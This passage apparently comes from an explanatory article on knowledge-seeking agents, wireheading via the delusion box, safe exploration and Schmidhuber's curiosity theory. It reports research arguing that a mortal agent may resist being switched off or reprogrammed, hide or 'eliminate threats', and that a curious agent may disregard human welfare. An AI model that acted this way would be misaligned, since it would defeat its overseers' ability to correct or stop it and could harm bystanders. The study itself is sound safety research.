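where each inner sum runs over the observations.

By Bayes' rule, ν(o)/ξ(o) is the factor by which the observation multiplies ν's weight. The first term is therefore the expected logarithm of that factor, which is the expected information gain. The second term is the average entropy that the environments themselves assign to the observation. An agent that knew the true environment would still face the entropy of that environment's own predictions. So

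expected surprisal = expected information gain + expected noise.

Neither term can be negative, and the noise term is zero if every candidate is deterministic. This is why the 2011 agents do well in worlds without chance.

Three coins illustrate the difference. The agent knows that the first is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The third is biased to land heads either 90% or 10% of the time, also with equal probability. The agent expects heads with probability 1/2 in each case, so the first toss of each coin has an expected surprisal of 1 bit.

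| Coin | Expected surprisal | Expected information gain | Expected noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two heads or two tails | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Heads 90% or 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits |

For the third coin, a toss has an entropy of 0.469 bits under either hypothesis, so the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The change in beliefs gives the same figure. If the coin lands heads, the probability of the heads-favouring hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old is 0.531 bits. If it lands tails, the probability of the other hypothesis rises to 0.9, and the divergence is the same.

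After one toss of each coin, the fair coin still has an expected surprisal of 1 bit and an expected information gain of zero. The double-sided coin's next toss is certain, so its expected surprisal and information gain are both zero. If the biased coin landed heads, it will land heads again with probability 0.82. Its second toss has an expected surprisal of 0.680 bits, of which 0.211 bits are expected information gain.

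Suppose two agents each plan 100 tosses with these coins. An agent that maximises surprisal can expect 100 bits of it. To get them, it can toss the double-sided coin and the biased coin at most once each, so it must toss the fair coin at least 98 times. An agent that maximises information tosses the double-sided coin once and the biased coin 99 times. It can expect to gain just under 2 bits, and 2 bits is all there is to know about the three coins.

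### The agent that seeks information

Orseau et al. built their agent, KL-KSA, on this distinction. Its utility is information gain, and it can work with any countable list of stochastic environments and any prior over them. They are most interested in the list of all computable stochastic environments, with a prior based on Solomonoff's.

Leike writes the value of a policy for KL-KSA as the average divergence of each environment's predictions under the policy from the mixture's predictions, weighted by the environments' current weights. The change in beliefs does not appear explicitly in this formula, which extends the first term of the decomposition from one observation to a series. The agent thus looks for experiments on which its candidate environments disagree. A fair coin is a poor experiment if all the candidates agree that it is fair.

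Information theorists call the same quantity the mutual information between the environment and the future observations. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* uses this form and lists both KL-KSA and earlier work by Storck and colleagues, from 1995, as examples of knowledge seeking. Orseau and his co-authors added the setting in which every computable stochastic environment is a candidate, and proved results about how the agent behaves there.

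The repair needs both a new utility and candidates such as "a fair coin", which assign probabilities to the results without specifying them. If every candidate is deterministic, surprisal and information gain are equal, so an agent that maximises information gain will still flip the coin as eagerly as Shannon-KSA.

The mixture ξ need not change. Leike notes that it can be defined equivalently as a weighted average of stochastic environments or as a sum over programs. A history's surprisal is the same under both definitions, but it divides differently into information and noise. If the candidates are programs, the result of a coin flip is a fact about the world that the agent did not know, whereas if they are stochastic environments, the fact to learn is that the coin is fair, and the result is chance. So the amount of information in an observation depends on which possibilities the agent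 treats as separate candidates, as well as on its predictions.

The list of all computable stochastic environments still includes deterministic ones, and some of these match any given finite record of coin flips. To test whether they would revive the agent's interest in the coin, suppose the agent gives half its belief to a fair coin and the other half to programs that list some number k of results and then print zeros. Each listed result takes two bits, one for the result and one to show whether the list continues, so a program that lists k results has weight ½ × 2^(−2k).

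After n flips, the fair coin has assigned the record a probability of 2^(−n). If the last flip was a 1, only programs that list at least n results can match the record. Their combined weight is 2^(−2n+1), compared with 2^(−n) for the coin, so after ten flips the odds are 512 to 1 in favour of the coin. Each further flip halves the programs' weight relative to the coin's, because a program that lists the results must be longer for each result as well as match it. With probability 1, the fair coin also comes to outweigh the deterministic environments in the full list of computable environments.

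KL-KSA may therefore flip a new coin several times before losing interest. This is sensible, since the agent has to find out that the coin is fair. How long that takes depends on which other biases the agent considers possible. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the first toss has an expected gain of 0.279 bits. After n tosses, when n is large, the expected gain from one more is about 0.72/n bits, so toss 1,001 adds less than a thousandth of a bit on average. The surprisal of that toss can still be a full bit if the coin is close to fair.

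The agent's interest in a source does not always fall from one observation to the next. If the biased coin lands heads and then tails, the second toss returns each hypothesis to its initial 50% and raises the expected gain of the next toss from 0.211 to 0.531 bits. Leike notes that the value of continuing to seek information can rise after an observation and that the size of such a change has no fixed bound.

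Over the same two tosses, the agent's beliefs move by 0.531 bits and then back by 0.737 bits. Because KL-KSA measures knowledge gained by divergence, it collects 1.268 bits of utility even though it ends with the beliefs it began with. If utility were the fall in entropy, the two tosses would add up to zero. The agent cannot plan to exploit this difference, because the two measures have the same expected value whatever it does. But its total utility in a single run does not reliably indicate how much it knows at the end.

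Orseau suggested in the interview that the new agent would also behave better in deterministic environments, though he offered this as an expectation and not as a theorem. It seemed to him that the agent would not be a "monomaniac" that stays on one source of information for too long, but might explore elsewhere and return later. The change in candidates could explain this. An agent that considers only deterministic programs treats every unexplained detail of a source as something to learn, while one that can attribute the details to chance may find another source more informative for the time being.

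### When there is too much to know

The total information the agent can expect to gain is at most the entropy of its prior. The universal prior has infinite entropy, so the agent needs a horizon or a discount.

A simpler prior has the same problem. It sorts the possible worlds into levels, with 2^k worlds on level k, and gives level k a total probability of 1/(k(k+1)), divided equally among its worlds. The level probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. Identifying a world on level k takes at least k bits, so level k contributes at least 1/(k+1) to the expected number of bits. The contributions are therefore at least 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

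The sum is infinite because the probability of more complex worlds falls too slowly to offset the extra bits they require. The sum is also infinite under the universal prior, which gives every world at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any computable prior, including this one, gives it.

A finite horizon removes the difficulty, as it does for Shannon-KSA. Leike uses a finite horizon and lists two alternatives for an infinite one, including a discount. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and binary observations, the agent's expected discounted information is at most 100 bits.

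The other is a prior with finite entropy, for which Leike credits a 2013 result by Lattimore. For example, each environment could get a weight proportional to 4^(−K(ν)) instead of 2^(−K(ν)). This keeps every candidate and makes the entropy finite, so the agent no longer has to discount the future. But it also doubles the penalty for complexity, so the agent is slower to accept complicated environments. An environment with a 500-bit description starts with a weight of about 2^(−1000), and the agent needs about 1,000 bits of evidence to accept it.

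### Learning about actions it does not take

A Bayesian agent whose candidate environments include the true one will learn the value of its own policy. Leike derives this from the fact that the mixture's predictions become more accurate for the observations that the policy produces. The result does not cover other policies. The agent that never pulls the lever correctly values its own routine at 5, but it continues to undervalue the lever, which would have yielded 10.

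KL-KSA does better because it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Orseau et al. show this and describe it as learning the true environment. An argument for this result is easiest to outline when the prior has finite entropy, because the total information the agent can expect to gain is then finite. The information it still expects to gain from its best plan must tend to zero, or the total would grow without limit. No other plan has a higher expected gain, so the expected gain of every plan tends to zero.

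The expected information of a plan is the weighted average of how far each environment's predictions diverge from the mixture's. None of these divergences is negative, so the true environment's share of the average cannot exceed the whole:

(weight of the true environment) · (its divergence from the mixture) ≤ expected information of the plan.

The weight on the left must not shrink to zero, because a tiny weight could make the left side small even when the divergence is large. In a random world, an unlucky run of observations can lower the true environment's weight for a while. But when the true environment generates the observations, the reciprocal of that weight never increases on average. With probability 1, the reciprocal therefore stays bounded and the weight stays above some positive number. The divergence then tends to zero for every plan, including those the agent never carries out.

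For example, suppose the true environment has 10% of the weight and the best plan is expected to yield 0.001 bits of information. The divergence is then at most 0.01 bits for any plan within the horizon. By Pinsker's inequality, the mixture's probability for any event under that plan is within about 6 percentage points of the true one. The agent can thus predict well while giving the true environment little weight, provided the other candidates make similar predictions.

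KL-KSA still needs evidence to learn what an action does, but that evidence can come from a different action. If the agent knows that two switches always do opposite things, it can learn what both do by pressing one. If nothing else reveals what the second switch does, pressing it is informative, so the agent will eventually press it. In the long run, KL-KSA leaves an action untried only if it can already predict the result.

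Like the 2011 guarantee, this one applies from the agent's current situation onward, so the agent need not learn what was behind a door that is now permanently locked.

Lattimore used the same property to make a reward-seeking agent explore. His BayesExp agent (2013), as Leike describes it, combines AIXI with KL-KSA. At each decision, it calculates how much information it expects to gain from the most informative plan. If this exceeds a threshold, the agent follows that plan for a full effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the reward-seeking policy. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so even slight doubts eventually lead the agent to explore. In the lever example, the reward-seeking agent's doubt amounts to 0.29 bits, so BayesExp will pull the lever once the threshold is low enough.

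BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall in reward tends to zero. No stronger guarantee can hold for it in every computable world, because it still loses reward from time to time by exploring. KL-KSA avoids this compromise only because it does not seek reward.

### What the agent does about traps

Orseau et al. show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which are situations after which its actions no longer reveal anything. A known trap has no value for KL-KSA, as for the 2011 agent, and by entering one the agent gives up everything it could have learned elsewhere. Orseau et al. also report toy experiments in which the agent behaved as they expected.

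A suspected trap is different, because the agent learns something by testing it. Suppose the agent thinks a door is equally likely to be a trap or harmless, so opening it provides 1 bit of information. The rest of the world provides a steady 0.1 bits per step, and the agent discounts future information by a factor of 0.99 per step. The agent leaves the door alone, because it then expects 10 bits of discounted information. If it opened the door, it would gain 1 bit immediately but have only a 50% chance of continuing, for an expected total of 1 + 0.5 · 9.9, or 5.95 bits.

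Now suppose the agent can gain r bits per step from the rest of the world. Leaving the door alone is worth 100r, while opening it is worth 1 + 49.5r, so opening it is better once r falls below about 0.02 bits. As the agent learns more about its world, it has less to lose by ending its exploration, but resolving its doubt about the door is still worth a full bit. If nothing safer can resolve that doubt, the agent will eventually open the door.

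The theorem about untaken actions leads to the same conclusion. The agent cannot learn to predict what the door would do while it remains evenly split between the possible outcomes, so it has to find other evidence or open the door. It is therefore protected from traps that it can recognise from a distance, but it may only postpone testing others until it has learned most of what it can elsewhere. It learns more this way than by testing the door first, but it can still end up in the trap.

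Reward-seeking agents face a similar problem if they must become optimal in every environment. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, any agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every stochastically computable environment is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The result concerns reward and does not apply directly to KL-KSA, but the difficulty is related, because an agent that must eventually settle every doubt that could matter to its goal may have to test actions that it cannot survive.

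## Can the agent fool itself, and is its curiosity safe?

A trap cuts an agent off from the world, and an agent that controls its own sensors could do the same to itself by feeding them whatever its utility function scores highest. Ring and Orseau introduced their knowledge-seeking agent in a study of this danger. They compared four agents and concluded that only the knowledge-seeking one resists it.

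### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau put a hypothetical device, the delusion box, between the agent and the world. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The world returns an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent sees only the result. At first the program passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with, for example, one that always shows a blue sky. The box represents any way an agent could rewrite its own inputs.

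Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the box matches this experiment exactly only for agents with a reward signal. For other agents the comparison is an extrapolation, though he thinks it is a natural one.

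The reward seeker's reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation, so the agent can program the box to show a 1 forever. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the reward it expects per step if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

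P > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is 2/3 for r = 0.5 and about 0.91 for r = 0.9. Both estimates are biased against the box, so the agent may turn to it sooner. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make P as high as their argument requires.

The goal seeker receives a utility of 1 once, when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose faking the goal with the box takes 3 steps and reaching it in the world takes 10. Using the box is then worth at least P · 2^(−3) and reaching the goal in the world at most 2^(−10), so the agent uses the box if P exceeds 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. The box has no such advantage if reaching the goal in the world takes just as few steps.

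The prediction seeker makes about −log ρ(q) errors before it learns to predict a world q. Suppose the worlds with a box have a total weight of 1/16, and the actual world, which is one of them, has a weight of 2^(−500). The agent makes about 4 errors before it finds out that there is a box, but would make up to 500 to learn the rest of the world. Once the worlds with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output a predictable sequence and never has to learn the rest.

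The reward seeker can falsify its reward and still see everything else. To fool themselves, the goal seeker and the prediction seeker must replace their observations, so they no longer see the real environment. Ring and Orseau find this closer to human drug use than the reward seeker's behaviour, because the reward seeker can still reason and receive information.

### Why the knowledge seeker leaves the box alone

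In the example with 500 errors, a knowledge seeker that relied entirely on the box could learn at most 4 bits. Every world with a box would show it the same programmed output, so it could never rule any of them out, and ρ(h) could not fall below 1/16. It could lower ρ(h) towards 2^(−500) by observing the world directly. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent "will not consistently use the delusion box".

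The word "consistently" allows for occasional use. An agent that is unsure whether the box works can learn something by trying it. It also loses nothing by running a program that swaps black and white, because it can reverse the swap. The only programs it has reason to avoid are those that discard information it could have used.

This conclusion applies to an agent that already knows the true world when it plans but still scores itself by its original belief. Ring and Orseau say only that they expect the learning agent to behave similarly. Orseau's later proof of asymptotic optimality supports this expectation for deterministic worlds and suitable horizons. But Ring and Orseau's own agent can postpone learning forever if it has time to spare, and it might leave the box running while it waits.

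Ring and Orseau call most of their claims "statements" and support them with "arguments", rather than using the words "theorem" and "proof". Hibbard (2012) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments are formal in style but incomplete as proofs.

### Can knowledge be faked?

In his interview with MIRI, Orseau gives a more general reason why the agent resists fooling itself. Knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows whatever it would put there. He says knowledge seeking may be the only non-trivial utility with this property.

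A short argument supports him in the case of KL-KSA, which values information gain. The agent knows which program it has sent to the box, so if it saw the raw observation, it could work out what the program would have shown. The agent can therefore learn no more about the world from the program's output than from the raw observation. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal with a known rule never increases the information it is expected to carry. Any plan is therefore at least as informative with the box off, apart from what the agent learns about the box itself.

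Surprisal is easier to fake. A deterministic program cannot increase it, but a box with a source of noise could surprise the agent forever, and Shannon-KSA would leave it on. Orseau concedes that one could regard the 2011 agent's addiction to noise as self-delusion. Ring and Orseau had argued that their agent would be drawn to the world behind the box because that world is more complex, but a noisy box produces more complex observations than the world does.

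The argument about the box also assumes that the agent's memory is intact. An agent that forgot how a machine works could learn it again and collect the same information twice. But a plan to forget and relearn has no value if the agent judges it by its present beliefs, because relearning would rule out no further worlds. This fits a general result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016), which concludes that the option of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

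The environment might also change the agent's memory without the agent requesting it. Orseau and Ring (2012) study this case in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* and show that in some environments only truly random behaviour can be optimal. Orseau says in the interview that it seems difficult in general for an agent to notice such changes. This could be serious for a knowledge seeker, because a false record can rule out the true world. ρ(h) would then fall below its usual lower bound, and the agent would count its mistake as knowledge.

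### Utilities defined on a model of the world

Hibbard wants to prevent self-delusion in agents that people build for many different purposes, and knowledge seekers are too specialised for that. His agent infers a model of the world from its history, then computes its utility from the state of the model. He compares this with caring about his dogs when they are out of sight. He is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he acts on that belief rather than on anything he currently sees.

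In his main example, the world has three hidden switches, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, v takes the previous value of r, and s is set by a rule that combines r and v but gives the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent can observe s and v but not r, and it scores 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. It can also overwrite both observations, so it has a simple delusion box.

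With the box off, the agent always knows r, because it saw the same value in s one step earlier. With the box on, it has to extrapolate, and the 1% errors accumulate. After 70 steps without real observations, its guess would be right only about 72% of the time, and eventually it would do no better than chance. The agent gains nothing from falsified observations, so it leaves the box off.

Hibbard acknowledges that this protection has limits. If the agent has perfectly learned a deterministic world, it no longer needs to observe, so it has no reason to avoid the box. He demonstrates the approach with examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. The designer must also describe what the agent should care about well enough for the agent to find it in a model that does not yet exist. For example, a utility that refers to the health of John Smith requires the agent to recognise both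 John Smith and health.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) accept that agents like Hibbard's avoid wireheading. They think the main drawback of these agents is that their utility function must be written by hand, especially if the agent's model is as opaque as a neural network. Their own agent infers what it should value from a reward signal. It may take an action only if the reward it expects to see afterwards matches the reward its candidate utility functions predict. A chess agent that rigged its sensor would be nearly certain of seeing a win, but its candidate utility functions would disagree about whether the position was a win, so the rule excludes rigging the sensor. This protection depends on the two predictions agreeing whenever the sensor has not been tampered with, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this robustly.

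Hibbard's agent and the knowledge seeker avoid the delusion box for similar reasons, since falsified observations leave both knowing less about the world. But the knowledge seeker values information about anything, so its utility function is easy to write down and needs no description of dogs, health or chess positions. This also means it has no particular reason to protect any of those things.

### Agents that can die

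In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. An infinitely fast computer outside the world runs whatever program the environment currently holds. Each action includes a proposal for the agent's next program, and each observation includes the program that will run next. The agent is mortal in the sense that the environment can replace its program with one that no longer pursues its utility.

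For comparison, they define a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 at each step if its program is still the original one, and 0 otherwise. It explores only as far as exploring helps it stay safe. If it comes to believe that an action deletes its program for a step, it may never try that action again, and so would not find out if the action later became harmless.

Ring and Orseau argue that a reward seeker with a delusion box turns into this survival agent. In their simple case, the agent's program can only be replaced by a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The original program can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, so the agent's reward is 1 exactly when its program is intact. The survival agent computes its utility the same way.

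The prediction seeker is in a similar position, but to stay safe it must look at the world, which exposes it to prediction errors. The goal seeker may first look for a safe place to use the box undisturbed. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could do this by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

A knowledge seeker also needs to keep its program, because a simpleton learns nothing, but survival alone cannot satisfy it. Ring and Orseau argue this for a related agent that receives a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If the environment replaces that agent's program, it sees only predictable zeros, so it must survive to be surprised. But an agent sealed in a bunker could keep its program forever and still learn nothing.

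They describe the mortal knowledge seeker as "somewhat more timorous". It puts off an experiment that might turn it into a simpleton, as it would a suspected trap, while the rest of the world is informative enough. If nothing could change its program, it would run the experiment without hesitation. The survival agent would refuse any such risk unless the result helped it survive.

As with traps, this caution fades once the agent has little else to learn. It might even choose certain death for enough information. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which an agent is offered more reward than it could get in any other way if it agrees to become a simpleton, and a utility maximiser accepts. A knowledge seeker would accept a similar offer if it gave the agent more knowledge than it expected to gain by staying intact.

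The infinitely fast computer still protects the agent's thinking from the world, even if the program is exposed. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove that protection and define a measure of intelligence for agents that are computed by the environment itself. In the interview with MIRI, Orseau describes the idea as asking which initial arrangement of bits in a block of memory somewhere in the world leads to the best expected future. He thinks the ordinary separation of agent and environment is safe as long as nothing can damage the robot's "skull", but he expects future systems to face an enormous number of attempts to tamper with their code.

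### Exploration that destroys the explorer

An agent can also come to harm without anyone tampering with it, because some experiments are fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), a later version of Cohen and Hutter's paper, shows how this follows from requiring an agent to be optimal. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might always be missing out.

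Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers reward seekers that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. They assume that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever (the No Heaven Assumption). They prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if recognisable opportunities to cause it keep coming up, each with at least some fixed probability of success. The agent is therefore either destroyed at some point or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer harm itself.

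For any sequence of actions and any number n, the proof uses an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has carried out the sequence n times, and then becomes a "heaven" that gives maximal reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent must do well in it. If the agent stopped after n − 1 attempts, it would never reach heaven, and the guarantee would fail. It therefore has to keep trying every sequence for as long as opportunities keep arising. If one of those sequences has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

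A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, as long as the opportunities occur with a positive frequency in the long run. Cohen and colleagues apply it to BayesExp, which seeks knowledge whenever there is enough to gain. They apply the stronger result to Inq, which also explores like a knowledge seeker but decides at random when to explore. With a suitable discount, Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal. The proof that this is impossible for reward seekers covers only deterministic behaviour, so it does not apply to Inq. Both agents try everything even if the No Heaven Assumption is false.

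The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. It may decide that further exploration is no longer worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. The theorem does not strictly apply to a pure knowledge seeker either, because it has no reward and so no heaven to look for. But it also has no other goal that could make it stop exploring.

The paper reviews several ways to make exploration safer. An agent can penalise risk, practise in a simulation, learn from demonstrations, or restrict itself to actions it can probably undo. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs. If its prior has finite entropy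 and its effective horizon stays bounded, the probability of handing over tends to zero, and in the limit Mentee collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 10 by 10 cells containing walls, reward dispensers and traps, with a 20% chance of a trap in each cell. A trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than BayesExp, Inq, an agent using Thompson sampling (which acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time) and the mentor itself. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The test favours Mentee because its mentor never makes a fatal mistake. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that even then only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward because of a wrong generalisation.

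### Harm to others

None of the knowledge-seeking utilities includes a term for anyone else's welfare, so an injury to a bystander matters to the agent only if it changes what the agent can learn.

Ring and Orseau nevertheless conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as designed and stays interested in the real world, where there are many ways to deceive oneself. This argument supports the agent's reliability but doesn't show that the design is good for other people, a question that neither their paper nor Orseau's interview discusses.

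Hibbard wants agents to observe the world accurately so that they carry out their designers' intentions, but a knowledge seeker could observe perfectly while ignoring those intentions. He also cites Daniel Dewey's argument that artificial agents will alter their environments to maximise their utility without achieving what their designers wanted. This concern applies to knowledge seekers too, since the most informative state of the world need not be one people would want to live in.

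A curious agent may protect complex things, including living ones, because it can learn from them, but only while it is still learning quickly by watching them. Suppose it can watch an animal or take it apart, and taking it apart would yield 50 bits at once. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay reduces the value of those 50 bits by 1%, or half a bit. The agent therefore keeps watching as long as that yields more than half a bit per step, and takes the animal apart once it yields less.

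A second danger is that a mortal knowledge seeker, one that others might switch off or reprogram, has a reason to stop them, because it would lose everything it could still learn. Ring and Orseau mention eliminating threats only for the goal seeker, but any agent that needs its program intact could do the same.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is also relevant here because it covers any event, including an accident that kills a bystander. Under their assumptions, a reward seeker that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will either cause that accident or lose the opportunity to cause it. To address this risk, Mentee lets someone trustworthy choose the experiments. A knowledge seeker could also have a mentor, but it would then give up the complete autonomy that Orseau considers one of its attractions.

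## What is Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity as compression progress?

The knowledge-seeking agents have unlimited computing power, so they soon find every computable pattern in their observations. Real learners often overlook patterns, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber based his theory of curiosity on this limitation. In the mature version of the theory, from 2006 to 2010, an agent stores everything it observes and keeps trying to compress the record. Whenever it finds a shorter description, it receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. This reward is intrinsic, because the agent computes it from its own learning rather than receiving it from the environment.

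The theory grew out of a series of programs that Schmidhuber and his colleagues began building in 1990. Each program rewarded something different, usually because the previous reward had turned out to be flawed.

### Reward for prediction error

The first design has two neural networks. A model learns to predict the agent's next input from past inputs and actions, and a controller chooses the actions. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* explains that an imperfect model may lead the controller to repeat one action forever, so the model never learns what the other actions would do.

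One remedy is to add some randomness to the actions. Schmidhuber also proposes a more sophisticated remedy, giving the controller extra reward whenever the model's predictions are wrong. The controller then looks for situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns from them, its errors shrink and so does the reward, so the controller moves on as if "bored". *Unsupervised Minimax* (Schmidhuber, 2019) later described this as a game in which each network minimises what the other maximises.

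The paper's three experiments, one on a flip-flop circuit and two on balancing a pole, do not test the curiosity reward. Schmidhuber implemented it in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). There the model has an extra output that predicts the size of its own error, and the controller is trained to maximise that output.

The scheme assumes that errors shrink with practice, an assumption Schmidhuber later called optimistic. A screen of random dots produces errors however long the model trains, so the reward never stops. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem, and the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent has it too.

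### Reward for improvement

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposes rewarding the model's improvement instead of its errors. He made this change because of noise and because some parts of the world are much harder to learn than others. To begin with the easy parts, a learner must estimate how much it would gain from practice, which it cannot do from the size of its current error.

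The new system has four networks: the model, the controller, a network that estimates the value of each action, and a confidence network that estimates how large the model's error will be in a given situation. After every step the model learns from what happened, and the confidence network updates its estimate. The reward is the estimated error before the update minus the estimated error after it.

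Suppose the agent can watch two blinking lights. One follows a rule that the model can learn, and the other blinks at random. The confidence network at first predicts an error of 0.5 for each, so the 1990 reward for watching either light would be 0.5. Under the 1991 scheme, the agent gets a reward of 0.05 when the regular light's predicted error falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and a total of 0.5 by the time it reaches zero. The random light's predicted error stays near 0.5, so watching it gives no reward on average.

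This reward depends on the confidence network's estimate, which can be wrong. If the network initially estimates an error of only 0.1 for the random light, the estimate has to rise to 0.5, and the agent receives a total reward of −0.4 for learning that the light is unpredictable.

Schmidhuber also describes a version without a confidence network, in which another network learns to predict how learning will change the model's output. The reward is the size of the predicted change. Noise pushes the model's output up about as much as down, so the predicted change is close to zero.

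In the experiment, an agent moved around a two-dimensional world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. Schmidhuber compared it with random search, then a common way to train such models. He measured the model's squared error on the deterministic reactions. With curiosity, this error fell up to ten times faster, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve. This measure favours the method, because ignoring the random reactions doesn't increase the measured error.

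### Reward for information in a random world

*Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) describes a reward for agents that need to know the odds of random events. The agent always knows which state it is in. Each action has fixed but unknown probabilities of leading to each possible next state, and the agent estimates them by counting how often each result has occurred. Its reward is the amount by which the latest observation changes these estimates.

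They propose three measures of that change: the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, the absolute change in the entropy of the estimated distribution, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new estimates from the old. They expect the choice to make little difference because all three shrink in proportion to 1/c after c trials of an action.

An agent rewarded for the divergence between its old and new estimates can collect only a finite total from one coin, while an agent rewarded for the absolute changes can collect an unlimited total, though ever more slowly. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses. The next toss changes the estimate for each side by about 0.005, so the absolute changes add up to about 0.01, while the divergence is about 0.00007 bits. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the sum of the absolute changes is ten times smaller, but the divergence is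 a hundred times smaller.

The smaller of two test worlds has ten states in a row and ten actions. In each of the first nine states, nine actions do nothing and the tenth moves the agent to the next state. In the last state, every action sends the agent to one of the ten states at random, so almost everything that takes long to learn is there. Storck and colleagues measured the total divergence between the estimated and the true probabilities. The curious agents started more slowly than random search and were about level with it after 8,192 steps. After 262,144 steps, their total divergence was 0.35, against 1.07 for random search.

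The larger world has the same layout with 100 states and 100 actions. An agent that acts at random needs about 100 steps to advance by one state, so it takes almost 5,000 steps to return to the last state from an average starting point. An agent that knows the way needs about 50. Storck and colleagues recorded how long each agent took to bring the total entropy of its estimates to a given level. The true total entropy is 460.5, using natural logarithms.

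| Entropy reached | Steps, random search | Steps, curious agent |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 3 million | 1.1 million |
| 370 | 29 million | 2.5 million |
| 459 | 1.6 billion | 26 million |

The curious agent was about 60 times faster than random search at the highest level in the table. But this world is close to the worst case for random search, because all the uncertainty lies at the end of a long corridor, which a random walker rarely reaches. Storck and colleagues say that better competitors should be tested.

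The 1995 paper gives figures for the absolute changes and the entropy, the two measures that worked best. Schmidhuber's later reviews describe the 1995 reward as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for which the paper gives no figures.

### Programs that bet against each other

Counting how often things happen cannot reveal every regularity. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the example of π, whose digits look random to a statistical learner. An agent has to search through programs to find the short one that prints these digits.

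Between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber built a system with two modules, which he calls the left brain and the right brain. Both can write and modify programs in a general programming language. Either module can propose a program as an experiment and bet on its result. The other module can decline the bet, or accept it by predicting a different result. If it accepts, the system runs the program and transfers the stake from the loser to the winner.

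A module gains reward only by finding results that it can predict and its opponent cannot. Neither module can expect to gain from a coin flip. A result also stops earning reward once the opponent has learned to predict it, so both modules have to keep finding new ones. Running programs takes time, and the modules try to maximise reward per unit of time, which favours experiments that run quickly. Schmidhuber reports that the system went through several stages of development, both with and without external reward.

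In this system, novelty depends on what the opposing module has already learned. A regularity that both modules have learned brings no reward, even if one of them discovered it only a moment earlier. The system also does not separately measure how much a discovery explains, whereas the later theory does so by measuring compression.

### The formal version

Prediction and compression are closely related, because a good predictor can be used to encode observations in few bits. Suppose a 300-bit predictor is right about all but 100 of 10,000 binary observations. The predictor and the positions of its mistakes are enough to recover the whole history. At 14 bits per position, they take 1,700 bits in total instead of 10,000. Information theorists call this combination of a model and the data encoded with it a two-part code.

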